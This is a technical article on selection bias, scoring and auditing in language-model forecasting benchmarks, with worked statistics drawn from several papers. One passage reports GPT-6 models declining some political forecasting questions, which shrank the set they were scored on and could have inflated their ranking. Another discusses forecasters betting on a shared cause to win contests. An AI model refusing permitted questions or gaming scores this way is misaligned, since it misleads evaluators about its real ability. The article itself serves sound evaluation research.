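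Another repair, which *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* calls reference class spanning, adds questions instead of removing them. The researchers started with questions written from news articles, which mostly had Yes answers, and had GPT-4o change one or two components of each while keeping the theme and deadline. A question about whether Tesla would upgrade the software of more than 1.5 million vehicles in China led to one about Ford doing so in the United States. A question about India's wheat and rapeseed harvest led to others about wheat and sugarcane in Pakistan and wheat and hazelnuts in Turkey.

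In this way, 221 questions grew to 4,763. A search model then looked up the answers, with an error rate below 5% in the researchers' tests. Looking up the answers is an important improvement on inventing a false detail and recording No, because the answer to an altered question can turn out to be Yes.

The new base rate depends on the number of altered versions per original question. Suppose the answer to every original is Yes, and similar events naturally happen 10% of the time. With one altered version per original, 55% of the answers will be Yes on average. With five the share is 25%, and with 20 it is 14%. Adding many altered versions therefore brings the set close to the natural rate, while stopping at an even balance leaves it far off. Dropping the originals would remove the rest of the excess. The researchers instead kept all the news-based questions and only some of the altered ones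 in the 1,000-question subset they used to compare forecasters.

Spanning has other drawbacks. The researchers discarded 2,095 questions, or 44%, because the search model could not establish an answer or contradicted the source article. These losses could push the share of Yes answers back up, since No answers about obscure events are harder to confirm. Altering a question can also leave details that look out of place. The figure of 1.5 million vehicles came from a story about Tesla, and nobody following Ford would have had a reason to choose it. Paleka, the lead author of both papers, and co-authors later found that this process still produced over-specific questions. The 4,763 questions also came from just 221 originals, about 22 from each, and questions from the same original may well share an outcome.

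### When the mix reverses a ranking

A ranking can depend on the mix of easy and hard questions, just as it depended on the mix of sources in ForecastBench's first round. If forecaster A is better on routine questions and forecaster B is better on contested ones, their ranking can depend on how many of each kind the set contains.

| Question set | A's Brier score | B's Brier score | Better forecaster |
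|---|---|---|---|
| Routine questions only | 0.05 | 0.08 | A |
| Contested questions only | 0.24 | 0.20 | B |
| 80% routine, 20% contested | 0.088 | 0.104 | A |
| 30% routine, 70% contested | 0.183 | 0.164 | B |

The ranking changes when routine questions make up 57% of the set. A filter for difficulty can easily move the share of routine questions past that point. From 800 routine and 200 contested candidates, a filter that kept all the contested questions and 86 of the routine ones would produce the last row. Skill scores would not reveal the problem. Both forecasters have the same reference score on any one set, so B would stay ahead.

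Li and colleagues' results may contain a real case. Claude Opus 4.6 beat the larger of the two Qwen models overall, scoring 0.192 against 0.210 (lower is better), but Qwen led by 0.183 to 0.222 on the 98 questions about politics and geopolitics. Those subjects made up 7% of the set. If each model kept its lead, Qwen would win overall on any set where they made up more than about 36%. FutureSearch's groups for US government policy, diplomacy, Gaza, Iran and elections add up to 38%. However, 98 questions are too few to be confident that Qwen's lead is real.

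### Many questions about one situation

Bosse and colleagues list independent outcomes as a primary quality of a good question set, but some of their 121 questions about Gaza diplomacy depend on the same negotiations. For example, one asks whether at least ten hostages would be released under an agreement, and another asks whether at least 2,170 aid trucks would be collected from the crossings in December. Other questions, such as whether New Zealand would recognise a Palestinian state, are less closely connected.

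If a set has n questions, and m of them have scores with an average correlation of ρ, the average score is only as precise as one from

n² / (n + m(m − 1)ρ)

independent questions. This assumes that all the other questions are independent and that scores vary equally on every question. With n at 1,499 and m at 121, the effective numbers are as follows.

| Average correlation among Gaza questions | Effective number of questions |
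|---|---|
| 0 | 1,499 |
| 0.05 | 1,010 |
| 0.1 | 761 |
| 0.3 | 384 |

A correlation of 0.1 among 8% of the questions would halve the effective size of the whole set. Bosse and colleagues do not report the actual correlation or mention correcting their intervals for it. At 0.1, the interval around Gemini 3 Pro's Brier score would widen from 0.123–0.146 to about 0.118–0.150, without counting any other related questions.

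A skewed question set matters less for ranking models, because an error that they all share cancels out in the comparison. But the skew favors one model over another when their predictions differ, for example if one expects talks to end in a deal and the other expects them to collapse.

Outcomes can also be related across time. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) tested a forecasting system called BLF on ForecastBench questions. The 200 data-series questions had 591 outcomes because most resolved at several horizons. Outcomes of the same question can be related, since a share price that has fallen after a week will often still be down after a month. For some comparisons, Murphy computed intervals by resampling whole questions, which keeps these related outcomes together. The main comparison with rival systems resampled individual outcomes, so it probably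 overstates how certain BLF's lead on data series is.

### The reward for betting on a shared cause

Correlation can also give forecasters a reason to be overconfident. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden coin toss. If the coin lands heads, every later flip has a two-thirds chance of heads, and if it lands tails, the chance is one-third. A forecaster who does not know the hidden result should give heads a 50% chance on every flip. The table shows the expected Brier scores of this forecaster and of two who gamble on the hidden result.

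| Forecast for every flip | Hidden coin is heads | Hidden coin is tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.278 |

The honest forecaster has the best average but almost never wins a long contest against both gamblers. In a real test, the hidden coin could be a US presidential election that affects dozens of questions about policy the following year. The winner of one 2022 contest admitted choosing answers to maximise the chance of coming first. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether language models do anything similar. Even if they don't, a tester who picks the top model out of many will tend to pick one whose biases happened to suit the period.

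A forecaster would gain little by gambling on FutureSearch's set if Gaza is the only shared cause. A successful gamble like the one in the table would improve the score on the 121 questions by 0.028 and the overall score by about 0.002, compared with a gap of 0.006 between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini. The possible gain would be much larger on a set written entirely from a few weeks of election news.

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate periods. If the results in each of five periods depended on a separate, independent coin flip, a gambler would beat the honest forecaster in all five only about 3% of the time. Each test needs a new forecast date as well as new deadlines, because otherwise the same election could still be undecided at the start of every test.

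The number of competitors matters too. Dominus compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market prices the forecasters had seen on platform questions. About 90 were not clearly worse than the price, and chance alone would make about two of those look significantly better. The two that did were an AI system from the company Cassi and the superforecasters. Others had singled out both before Dominus ran the tests, so luck is a less likely explanation than the count alone suggests.

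### The Brier Index

ForecastBench now reports results on a different scale. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define the Brier Index as

(1 − √Brier score) × 100%

Perfect foresight scores 100% on the index, and always answering 50% scores 50%. When the index was introduced in 2026, superforecasters scored 70.6% and the best AI systems scored 67.9%. These figures are not the percentage of questions answered correctly. A forecaster who gave 51% to everything that happened and 49% to everything that didn't would be on the right side of 50% every time but score only 51%.

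The new scale is easier to read, but it doesn't adjust for base rates. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, describes 50% as the score of an uninformed guess, which is fair only when about half the answers are Yes. A forecaster who always answers 5% on a set where 5% of the answers are Yes gets an index of 78%, well above the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. Base rates also affect scores on individual subjects within a set. On FABENCH's technology questions, 78% of which resolved Yes, a constant forecast of 78% would get 58.6%, slightly more than GPT-6 Astra's 58.4% across all subjects.

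The size of a gap also depends on the difficulty of the set. Lowering a Brier score by 0.01 adds 1.0 point to the index when the score starts at 0.25 but 2.4 points when it starts at 0.05, so the same improvement looks larger on an easy set.

Kučinskas and colleagues first claimed that the index always rewards honest probabilities, then corrected this after readers objected. On a single question, the index depends on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, so a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance would do best on average by answering 100%. This incentive to exaggerate almost disappears with ten independent questions. It would fade more slowly if the questions shared a cause, but ForecastBench uses hundreds of questions on many subjects. Converting Brier scores to the index never changes a ranking by average Brier score, because the conversion comes after the averaging.

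### When forecasters answer different questions

So far, the forecasters in each comparison have mostly answered the same questions. When they answer different questions, the set can directly favour one of them. Murphy estimates that differences in question difficulty account for 62% of the variation in scores. Comparing two systems on the same questions removes this part of the variation.

Comparing scores from different question sets can be misleading, as BLF's results show. BLF had an overall Brier Index of 73.3 on two sets of questions, from October and November 2025. Grok 4.20 had 70.5, but it had answered only the October set. BLF scored 71.9 on that set, so half of its apparent 2.8-point lead came from its better results in November. The remaining 1.4 points could easily be due to chance.

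A model can also change the set of questions it is scored on by refusing to answer some of them. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol declined some of FABENCH's political questions, and Wang and colleagues scored each model only on the questions it answered. GPT-6 Astra finished 0.4 points ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the Brier Index. Answering five more questions with an average Brier score of 0.35 would have erased almost all of that lead. ForecastBench discourages skipping by filling in missing forecasts at 50% and requiring models to answer at least 95% of the questions.

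Restricting every comparison to shared questions is not always possible. ForecastBench's superforecasters answered one set in July 2024, and AI systems released in 2026 answer new ones. Bastani and colleagues therefore describe a difficulty-adjusted Brier score. It treats each score as a sum:

forecaster's score on a question = forecaster's general level + question's difficulty + chance

For data-series questions, a statistical model estimates the first two parts from all the forecasters who answered overlapping questions. Suppose one forecaster scores 0.10 on an easy set, another scores 0.18 on a hard set, and a third answers both, scoring 0.12 on the easy set and 0.22 on the hard one. The hard set seems to be 0.10 harder, so the second forecaster's score is equivalent to about 0.08 on the easy set, which is better than the first forecaster's 0.10. For platform questions, the difficulty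 is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due.

Dominus reports a simulation by the Forecasting Research Institute in which the adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with forecasters' true ability, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores.

The adjustment assumes that a hard question is equally hard for everyone. In the rank-reversal example, contested questions raised A's score by 0.19 but B's by only 0.12. Suppose A answered only the mostly routine set, scoring 0.088, and B only the mostly contested one, scoring 0.164. If the difficulty of each kind of question is the average of the two forecasters' scores on it, the adjusted scores are −0.008 for A and −0.010 for B. The adjustment removes the misleading gap of 0.076, but it makes both forecasters look better than average because each mostly answered the kind of question on which they did better than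 the other.

A forecaster who always answers 50% is an extreme case, with a Brier score of 0.25 on every question. The adjusted score is 0.20 on a set where the market scored 0.05 and 0.10 on a set where it scored 0.15, so the forecaster seems to improve just by getting harder questions. Dominus found a milder version of this in ForecastBench. When the market's Brier score on a question was higher by 0.05, the average forecaster's was higher by only about 0.034, so the adjusted score improved by 0.016. That is nearly as large as the superforecasters' whole advantage over the market, which was 0.017. But strong forecasters showed much less of this pattern, and Dominus estimated that the superforecasters' particular mix of questions had changed their adjusted score by less than 0.001.

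Before converting adjusted scores to the Brier Index, ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of all its resolved platform questions, which changes as new ones resolve. Between April and August 2026 this average rose by 37%, and the superforecasters' index on platform questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 without any change in their forecasts. Cassi's system overtook them because its adjusted score was better, not because of this rise, since ForecastBench adds the same amount to everyone's score. But someone comparing the April and August figures would wrongly conclude that the superforecasters had got worse.

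These comparisons support the Forecasting Research Institute's conclusion that AI systems have probably matched superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the statistical link to the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable every month. The objection is strongest for data-series questions, where the link depends on a chain of models that answered overlapping question sets. ForecastBench stops using a model to estimate difficulty a year after its training cutoff. Platform questions don't need this chain, but the superforecasters have only 57 resolved platform questions, compared with as many as 3,076 for an AI entry. The new round of human forecasts planned for autumn 2026 would allow a direct comparison on shared questions.

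Even a perfect difficulty adjustment corrects only for differences in which of the existing questions each forecaster answered. FutureSearch's five models all answered the same questions, so subtracting each question's difficulty would not change their ranking. If the verifiers had discarded most of the routine questions on which a lower-ranked model does best, that model would still rank just as low after the adjustment.

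## Auditing which questions were asked

A list of scores doesn't show which questions were discarded or never written. To find out what is missing, a reviewer needs the discarded candidates and a record of events that doesn't depend on the tester's choices. The procedure below starts with the tester's files and ends with new questions.

### 1. Write down the target population

Before looking at any results, the tester writes down which questions the test should represent. A usable statement specifies the subjects and regions, how far ahead the questions look, the answer format and the people who would want the answers. It also specifies whether an event that could prompt many questions, such as a round of peace talks that could prompt 50, counts once or once per question. A freight company might write, "Yes/no questions about European ports, customs rules and fuel prices in 2027, with answers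 within six months, counting each event once."

This step reveals mismatches that can be seen from the questions themselves. For instance, FutureSearch's questions all had deadlines within about ten weeks of the research, so they provide little evidence about forecasts for next year. Bosse and colleagues want a representative set, but they set out to test whether the questions are clear, correctly resolved, difficult, consequential and diverse. A set could have all five properties and still contain far too few routine questions.

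A written definition can't show whether the questions match it. A tester can also write the definition to fit whatever questions the pipeline produced, so it should be dated before the first question.

### 2. Compare what the filters kept with what they dropped

The tester saves every candidate question and, for each one dropped, records the step that dropped it and the reason. The reviewer then calculates the share of questions kept for each topic, region and forecast horizon. If the filters keep 20% of the questions about court cases and 5% of those about elections, a question about a court case is four times as likely to be kept, and the recorded reasons show which filter is responsible.

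*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* allows a partial audit, because it gives the number of questions left after each step. The filter for unsuitable types of answer removed 59% of the questions that reached it, about the same share as the first validity check removed. This filter keeps questions such as how many seats a party will win out of the finished dataset, OpenForesight. Nearly 65% of the answers in that dataset are names of people or places.

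In the same paper, when Llama picked the best of DeepSeek's three questions per article, it chose the first 43.6% of the time, the second 31% and the third 26.7% (the published figures add up to slightly more than 100%). Chandak and colleagues take this as a sign that DeepSeek's first attempts were better, but Llama may also favour whichever question is listed first. Shuffling the three questions before giving them to Llama would separate the two explanations. This test would be worth doing because a writer's first question is probably about the article's main event, so a preference for first questions would tilt the set further toward prominent events.

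FutureSearch could estimate how its filters affected the base rate without waiting for questions to resolve. Its fourth verifier estimated a probability for each candidate question, so FutureSearch could compare the average for the 1,499 questions it kept with the average for the 12,574 it dropped. If the averages were 40% and 20%, respectively, the filters probably raised the base rate. The estimates would reflect the verifier's own errors, including any bias toward Yes.

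Comparing actual base rates requires resolving a random sample of the dropped questions. If about 30% of them would resolve Yes, a sample of roughly 320 gives a margin of error of five percentage points. At 13 minutes each, the average in FutureSearch's manual check, that is about 70 hours of work. Some of the dropped questions will have no clear answer, so the comparison covers only those that do. Among 20 comparisons of topics and regions, about one will look significant by chance. The easiest way to test a significant difference is to see whether it appears again in the next batch of questions.

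However carefully the reviewer does this, the comparison begins with the candidates. It reveals nothing about events for which the model never wrote one.

### 3. Run forecasters that should fail

Some simple forecasters should not do well on a question set. These include one that answers 50% to every question, one that always gives the overall base rate, one that gives the base rate for each type of question, and a small classifier that reads only the question, like the one that did so well on Daily Oracle. If any of them scores close to a serious forecasting system, the set rewards something other than knowledge of the events.

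In its data-series questions, ForecastBench offers a clear case. Murphy sampled 200 of them and found that some templates always had the same answer.

| Template | Questions in the sample | Resolved Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Will a vaccine exist for a given disease? | 20 | 0 |
| Will conflict events exceed ten times their usual level? | 20 | 0 |
| Will a chess player's rating rise by at least 1%? | 10 | 0 |
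| Will a swimmer still hold a world record? | 5 | 5 |

A forecaster could get a nearly perfect score on these 55 questions, more than a quarter of the sample, by recognising the template. The template reflects real knowledge, since vaccines take years to develop, but once a forecaster has learned it, another 20 vaccine questions add almost nothing to the test.

Murphy also built a baseline with no language model in it. It copies the market price for platform questions and uses the base rate for the source and question type for data-series questions. It scored 69.9 on the Brier Index, where higher is better. Murphy's own system, BLF, beat it by a statistically significant 3.4 points. Cassi's system and Grok 4.20 did not beat it significantly, and Foresight-32B, a forecasting model from the company Lightning Rod Labs, scored slightly lower. Market prices contain a lot of human forecasting,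 so a good baseline score on the platform questions doesn't suggest that the question set is flawed. The data-series questions are more worrying, because base rates alone scored 58.3 on them and Cassi's system scored only 59.6.

FABENCH does worse on its earlier set of agent-written questions, from March 2026. A forecaster who answered 63% to every question, the set's share of Yes answers, would get an index of 51.7. Of the three models that Wang and colleagues ran on the set without search, two scored lower, at 51.3 and 49.2, and the third scored 54.1.

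These checks detect shortcuts and lopsided base rates, but a set can pass all of them and still be badly unrepresentative. For example, none of these forecasters would do well on a set made up only of close court cases, half of which resolve Yes. The classifier also needs thousands of questions to learn from, so its failure on a small set doesn't show that the set is free of shortcuts.

### 4. Have others write from the same seeds

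A reviewer can give the same few hundred randomly chosen seeds to several writers, such as the tester's own model, another developer's model and two or three professional writers of forecasting questions. The writers see only material from before the forecast date. Because the seeds are the same, differences in topic, horizon or share of Yes answers come from the writers.

Giving the later news reports to a further copy of the tester's model shows how much knowledge of the outcome matters. An outcome-blind writer leaves the natural odds of a Yes unchanged, while one who saw the reports multiplies them by a/b, the ratio between an event's chance of getting a question if it happens and if it doesn't. Dividing the odds in one set by the odds in the other therefore gives the a/b of the writer who saw the reports. Suppose 60% of that writer's questions resolve Yes and 35% of the outcome-blind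 writer's do. The odds are 1.5 and 0.54, so a/b is about 2.8. The writer was nearly three times as likely to ask about an event that happened. (This works only if both writers choose from the same events, which is why they need the same seeds.)

FABENCH's agents and Polymarket's users produced question sets for the same month with very different shares of Yes answers, but this comparison is loose because the two groups did not start from the same material. For the July release, Wang and colleagues ran 249 keyword searches for Polymarket contracts on the same events as their 254 agent-written questions. They found 21 matches. Only two had identical terms, and the other 19 used a different source to settle the question or treated postponement differently. Keyword searches miss some matches, but the low count suggests that agents looking through calendars and news mostly ask about different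 events than Polymarket's users do.

Even if the writers all agree, the question set may still be flawed. Language models from different developers may have the same habits, and professional question writers have their own. An event that none of the seeds mentions will be missing from every writer's list.

### 5. Check a complete register of events

Complete lists exist for some kinds of event. Parliaments publish every bill, and statistical offices publish calendars of releases. A reviewer can draw a random sample from such a register and count how many of the sampled events the pipeline asked about. The sample has to come from the register because a sample of the questions would leave out the events the pipeline missed.

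Suppose a parliament considered 1,000 bills last year and the pipeline wrote questions about 50 of them.

| | All bills | Bills with a question | Chance of a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became law | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Did not become law | 960 | 30 | 3.1% |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

Of all bills, 4% became law, compared with 40% of those in the question set. A bill that passed was 16 times as likely to get a question as one that did not. This difference could arise even if the question writer had no access to the outcomes, because bills with government support get more news coverage and also pass more often. Separate tables for government bills and other bills would show how much of the difference government support explains.

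If the register is large, the reviewer checks a sample of its events. If the pipeline produced questions about six of 300 sampled events, its coverage is about 2%, with a 95% interval from roughly 1% to 4%. If it produced questions about none of them, coverage could still be as high as 1%.

Wang and colleagues come closest to working from registers, because they use release calendars and a fixed-order list of 45 companies. But the fixed order is not random. If the list ran by reporting date, for example, companies that report early would fill the set. For March 2026, they also chose 300 questions, just under 1%, from the 31,550 Polymarket markets that closed after the first of the month. Polymarket records how each market ended, so a reviewer could easily compare the share of Yes answers among the selected questions, 22%, with the share among all 31,550.

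FutureSearch could count, for each industry, how many of its 500 company seeds still had a question after filtering, which would show whether the verifiers rejected questions about some industries more often than others.

Registers, like calendars, leave out unexpected events, so this step checks only the predictable part of the target population. It also counts an event as covered even if the only question about it is a poor one. For example, testers learn very little about forecasting whether a bill will pass this year from a question about whether it will pass by Friday.

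### 6. Reweight by the chance of inclusion

Once the reviewer knows how likely each kind of question was to enter the set, a weighted average can undo some of the bias. It gives more weight to questions that were less likely to be included.

As before, sᵢ is a forecaster's score on question i and πᵢ is the question's chance of entering the set. Let Iᵢ be 1 if it does enter and 0 if it doesn't. Give each question in the set a weight of 1/πᵢ and add up the weighted scores. Written as a sum over the whole target population, the total is

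Σ Iᵢsᵢ/πᵢ

Over many runs of the same procedure, Iᵢ averages πᵢ. The total therefore averages Σπᵢsᵢ/πᵢ, which is Σsᵢ, because the chances cancel. Dividing by the number of questions in the target population gives the plain average that the tester wants. That number is often unknown, but the weights themselves add up to it on average, by the same argument. The practical estimate is

Σ(sᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ(1/πᵢ)

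with both sums taken over the questions in the set. It has a slight bias in small sets, which fades as the set grows.

In the earlier example of forecasters A and B, the filter kept all 200 contested questions but only 86 of the 800 routine ones, on which A does better. A routine question's chance of being kept was 86/800, or about 0.11, so its weight is the inverse, 9.3. A contested question has a weight of 1.

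| Weight of a routine question | A's Brier score | B's Brier score | Better forecaster | Effective number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 0.183 | 0.164 | B | 286 |
| 5 (capped) | 0.110 | 0.118 | A | 169 |
| 9.3 (full correction) | 0.088 | 0.104 | A | 131 |

The full correction recovers the scores for all 1,000 candidates and puts A ahead again. But its unequal weights make the average less precise, as the last column shows. If scores vary equally on all questions, the effective number of questions is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is a question's weight. After weighting, the 286 questions are equivalent to only 131 equally weighted ones, which widens the margin of error by about 48%.

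Larger weights make the estimate less reliable. If the filter had kept only eight routine questions, each would have a weight of 100, and the 208 questions in the set would be worth about 12 equally weighted questions. If A gave 5% to one of those eight events and it happened, that question alone would add 0.09 to A's average, about as much as A's whole score. Capping the weights, as in the middle row, adds some bias but makes the estimate steadier.

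Weighting cannot correct for the absence of questions that had no chance of inclusion. If the filter had removed all 800 routine questions, π would be zero for each, and the weight 1/π would be undefined. A would still score 0.24 on the 200 contested questions, but A's overall score could be anywhere from 0.048 to 0.848, depending on the routine ones. Assuming that A does no worse on those than someone who always answers 50% lowers the upper limit to 0.248. The range is still too wide to rank A against anyone, and adding more contested questions would not narrow it.

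The correction also fails if the filter selects within a group. Suppose the 86 routine questions were the hardest of the 800, so that A scored 0.12 on them and B 0.10. The weighted averages would be 0.144 for A and 0.120 for B. B would wrongly lead again, because those 86 are weighted as if they were typical of the 800.

The chance that an event ends up in the test is hard to estimate because it is the product of the chances at each stage. If the tester samples one article in ten, the model asks about a given event in one article in five, and the filters keep one candidate in ten, the overall chance is 0.2% and the weight is its inverse, 500. Registers can be used to estimate the chances roughly for the events they list. The tester can also give rejected candidates a known chance of inclusion by letting a random share of them through the filters.

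FutureSearch could have kept a random 2% of the 12,574 candidates it dropped, adding about 250 questions with a weight of 50 each. A weighted average would then represent all the candidates, though the resulting 1,750 questions would give only about as much precision as 315 equally weighted ones. Many of the dropped candidates were duplicates or too vague to resolve, and the tester would want to exclude those from the target population before sampling.

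### 7. See whether results carry over to other questions

The steps so far look for causes of bias. A reviewer can also look for its effects by scoring the same forecasters on questions produced by a different method. Resampling the original questions can't replace this check. Gemini 3 Pro came first every time Bosse and colleagues resampled their questions, but any bias the verifiers introduced would remain in every resample.

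Agreement between the rankings from two question sets means little when there are few forecasters. Two models will appear in the same order half the time by chance, while five will do so once in 120 times. Small sets also produce noisy rankings, so some disagreement is expected. To estimate how much, the reviewer can split one set into random halves and compare their rankings. A different set of the same size as one half is a cause for concern only if its ranking differs from a half's ranking by more than the two halves differ from each other.

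#### A sample checked against a larger set

Murphy compared the 400 ForecastBench questions in the main study with a much larger collection. The sample came from two forecast dates in autumn 2025. Murphy chose those dates partly because many of their questions had resolved and rival systems had forecast them. About 100 of the 250 platform questions from each date had an outcome by 10 April 2026, and the sample includes all of those. Only 355 of the 400 questions are different, because some are repeated.

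After finishing the main experiments, Murphy ran the system on a larger collection of 23,150 resolved outcomes from 14 forecast dates between March 2025 and April 2026. The platform questions in the sample were easier than those in the larger collection by 6.5 points on the Brier Index, and the data-series questions were harder by 1.2 points. These differences partly cancel, so the overall index was about 72 on the sample and 69 on the larger collection.

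A small net difference can result from large differences that offset each other. BLF's index of 83.8 on the sample's platform questions corresponds to a Brier score of 0.026. An index 6.5 points lower corresponds to 0.052, twice as high. Some of this difference could be due to chance, since the 95% interval around 83.8 ran from 79 to 90. But someone who used the sample to judge how well BLF forecasts political and business events would probably overestimate its accuracy.

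Murphy expects the same shift for other systems, which would leave the comparisons intact. This assumption is fairly important because BLF led Cassi's system by 2.4 points on shared questions. In an analysis of 12 versions of the system, the choice of version explained 2.7% of the variation in scores. Another 35% remained after accounting for question difficulty. This remainder combines random differences between runs with cases where one version does unusually well on particular questions. If those cases make up a large part of it, a different sample of questions could easily change the ranking.

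The larger collection also contains only resolved questions, so the comparison can't detect a bias from leaving out questions that are still open.

#### Training on one kind of question

Chandak and colleagues tested whether skill learned on one kind of question helps with another. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B on 20,000 yes/no questions from Manifold, on 20,000 free-form questions that a model wrote from *Forbes* articles, or on 10,000 of each. They tested the copies on 207 free-form questions from the *Guardian* and on yes/no questions from Metaculus.

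Their score for free-form answers rewards justified confidence. A model that gives its answer a probability q scores 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. Higher scores are better, and a model with no confidence in its answer (q = 0) scores zero.

| Training questions | Score on free-form questions | Yes/no questions from Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.009 | Starting point |
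| Yes/no only | 0.004 | Improved |
| Free-form only | 0.086 | No improvement |
| Half of each | 0.065 | Improved |

Training on free-form questions alone did not help on Metaculus, and training on yes/no questions barely helped on free-form ones. Gains on a machine-written set therefore don't always carry over to human-written questions. The experiment doesn't show why, because the two kinds of training question differed in format, author and subject, and the Manifold questions went back five years. Machine-written yes/no questions from the same *Forbes* articles would help separate these explanations.

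The ranking of models also changed with the question set. The finished model, OpenForecaster-8B, scored better than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on the researchers' own free-form test, but GPT-OSS-120B was clearly ahead on 449 Metaculus questions from May to November 2025. On a third set, 86 questions from FutureX, OpenForecaster-8B had the highest accuracy of the models tested. It had trained mostly on free-form questions made in the same way as those in the first test, though from different news outlets. Changing the outlet is a useful check, but the question writer's tendencies and the question format stay the same.

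#### The same models on human- and machine-written sets

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* scored the same forecasters on 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold and on 1,000 questions generated from news. This is the right design for measuring how well scores on one set predict scores on the other, but the main text doesn't report that correlation. It does show that a conclusion about forecasting can depend on which set of questions is used.

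The researchers tested whether logically inconsistent forecasters are also inaccurate. In one check, they asked for the probability of an event and, separately, for the probability that it would not happen. The two should add up to 100%. On the human-written questions, larger violations were associated with worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.60. On the news-based questions the correlation was −0.36, so the less consistent forecasters did slightly better. Other checks had positive correlations on both sets of questions. One on conditional probabilities had correlations of 0.92 and 0.71, and the average over all ten checks had 0.62 and 0.49.

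The paper also compares Brier scores with error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test. The correlations are 0.55 for the human-written set and 0.38 for the news-based one. If two quantities have correlations r₁ and r₂ with a third, their correlation with each other must lie within

r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

If both published correlations were calculated from the same forecasters, the correlation between the two sets could be anywhere from −0.56 to 0.98. The rankings from the two sets could therefore agree almost perfectly or be partly reversed. The researchers released their forecasts and outcomes, so anyone could calculate the actual correlation.

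#### A different month

FABENCH gives a rough test across time. GLM 5.3 beat Qwen3.8-27B on the July questions and on the Polymarket questions from March, with and without the news archive. This is weak evidence because it compares only two models.

A more important result did not hold on the agent-written questions from March. In July, searching improved the scores of all eight models, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 3.5 points on the Brier Index from the archive. On the March questions, its score fell from 54.1 without search to 52.6 with the archive and 53.6 with filtered web search. The questions may be responsible, but Wang and colleagues also allowed at most 20 searches and page views per question in the March runs, compared with 100 in July. Rerunning March with the July limits would show whether the questions caused the drop.

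#### A later live test

The last check is to freeze the forecasting systems, write down the expected ranking and wait for new events. A live test removes leakage, which may affect a second backtest as well as the first. But if the same pipeline writes the new questions, the test will have the same selection bias, so it would be better to draw them from a register.

Paleka and colleagues recommend that developers support their final claims by trading on prediction markets for profit, and that they report the results by topic and horizon. Profit is hard to fake, but it still depends on which markets exist. A system that profited on Polymarket might have made most of its money on sport.

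### Which steps researchers have carried out

The table covers what the papers' main texts and the appendices discussed above report.

| Step | Bosse and colleagues | Chandak and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Murphy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | General aim | General aim | Events many people follow | Resolved ForecastBench questions |
| Kept and dropped candidates | Totals only | Counts at each step | Totals only | Sample compared with larger set |
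| Forecasters that should fail | Base rate, as part of the score | Zero-confidence answer | Constant forecasts | Prices and base rates |
| Other writers | None | Stronger model for later sets | Agents and Polymarket users | Several platforms |
| Register | Seeds for all S&P 500 firms | None | Calendars and company lists | None |
| Inverse-probability weights | None | None | None | None |
| Other questions | Resampling only | Other outlets, FutureX, Metaculus | Earlier month | 14 forecast dates |

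Outsiders can do some of the missing checks if the question set and its outcomes are released. They can run the forecasters that should fail, look events up in a register, or test the same models on a second set. But they can't compare kept candidates with dropped ones, because only the tester has the dropped questions. Releasing those would take little effort, and even a random tenth of FutureSearch's rejects, about 1,250 questions, would be enough to check most topics.
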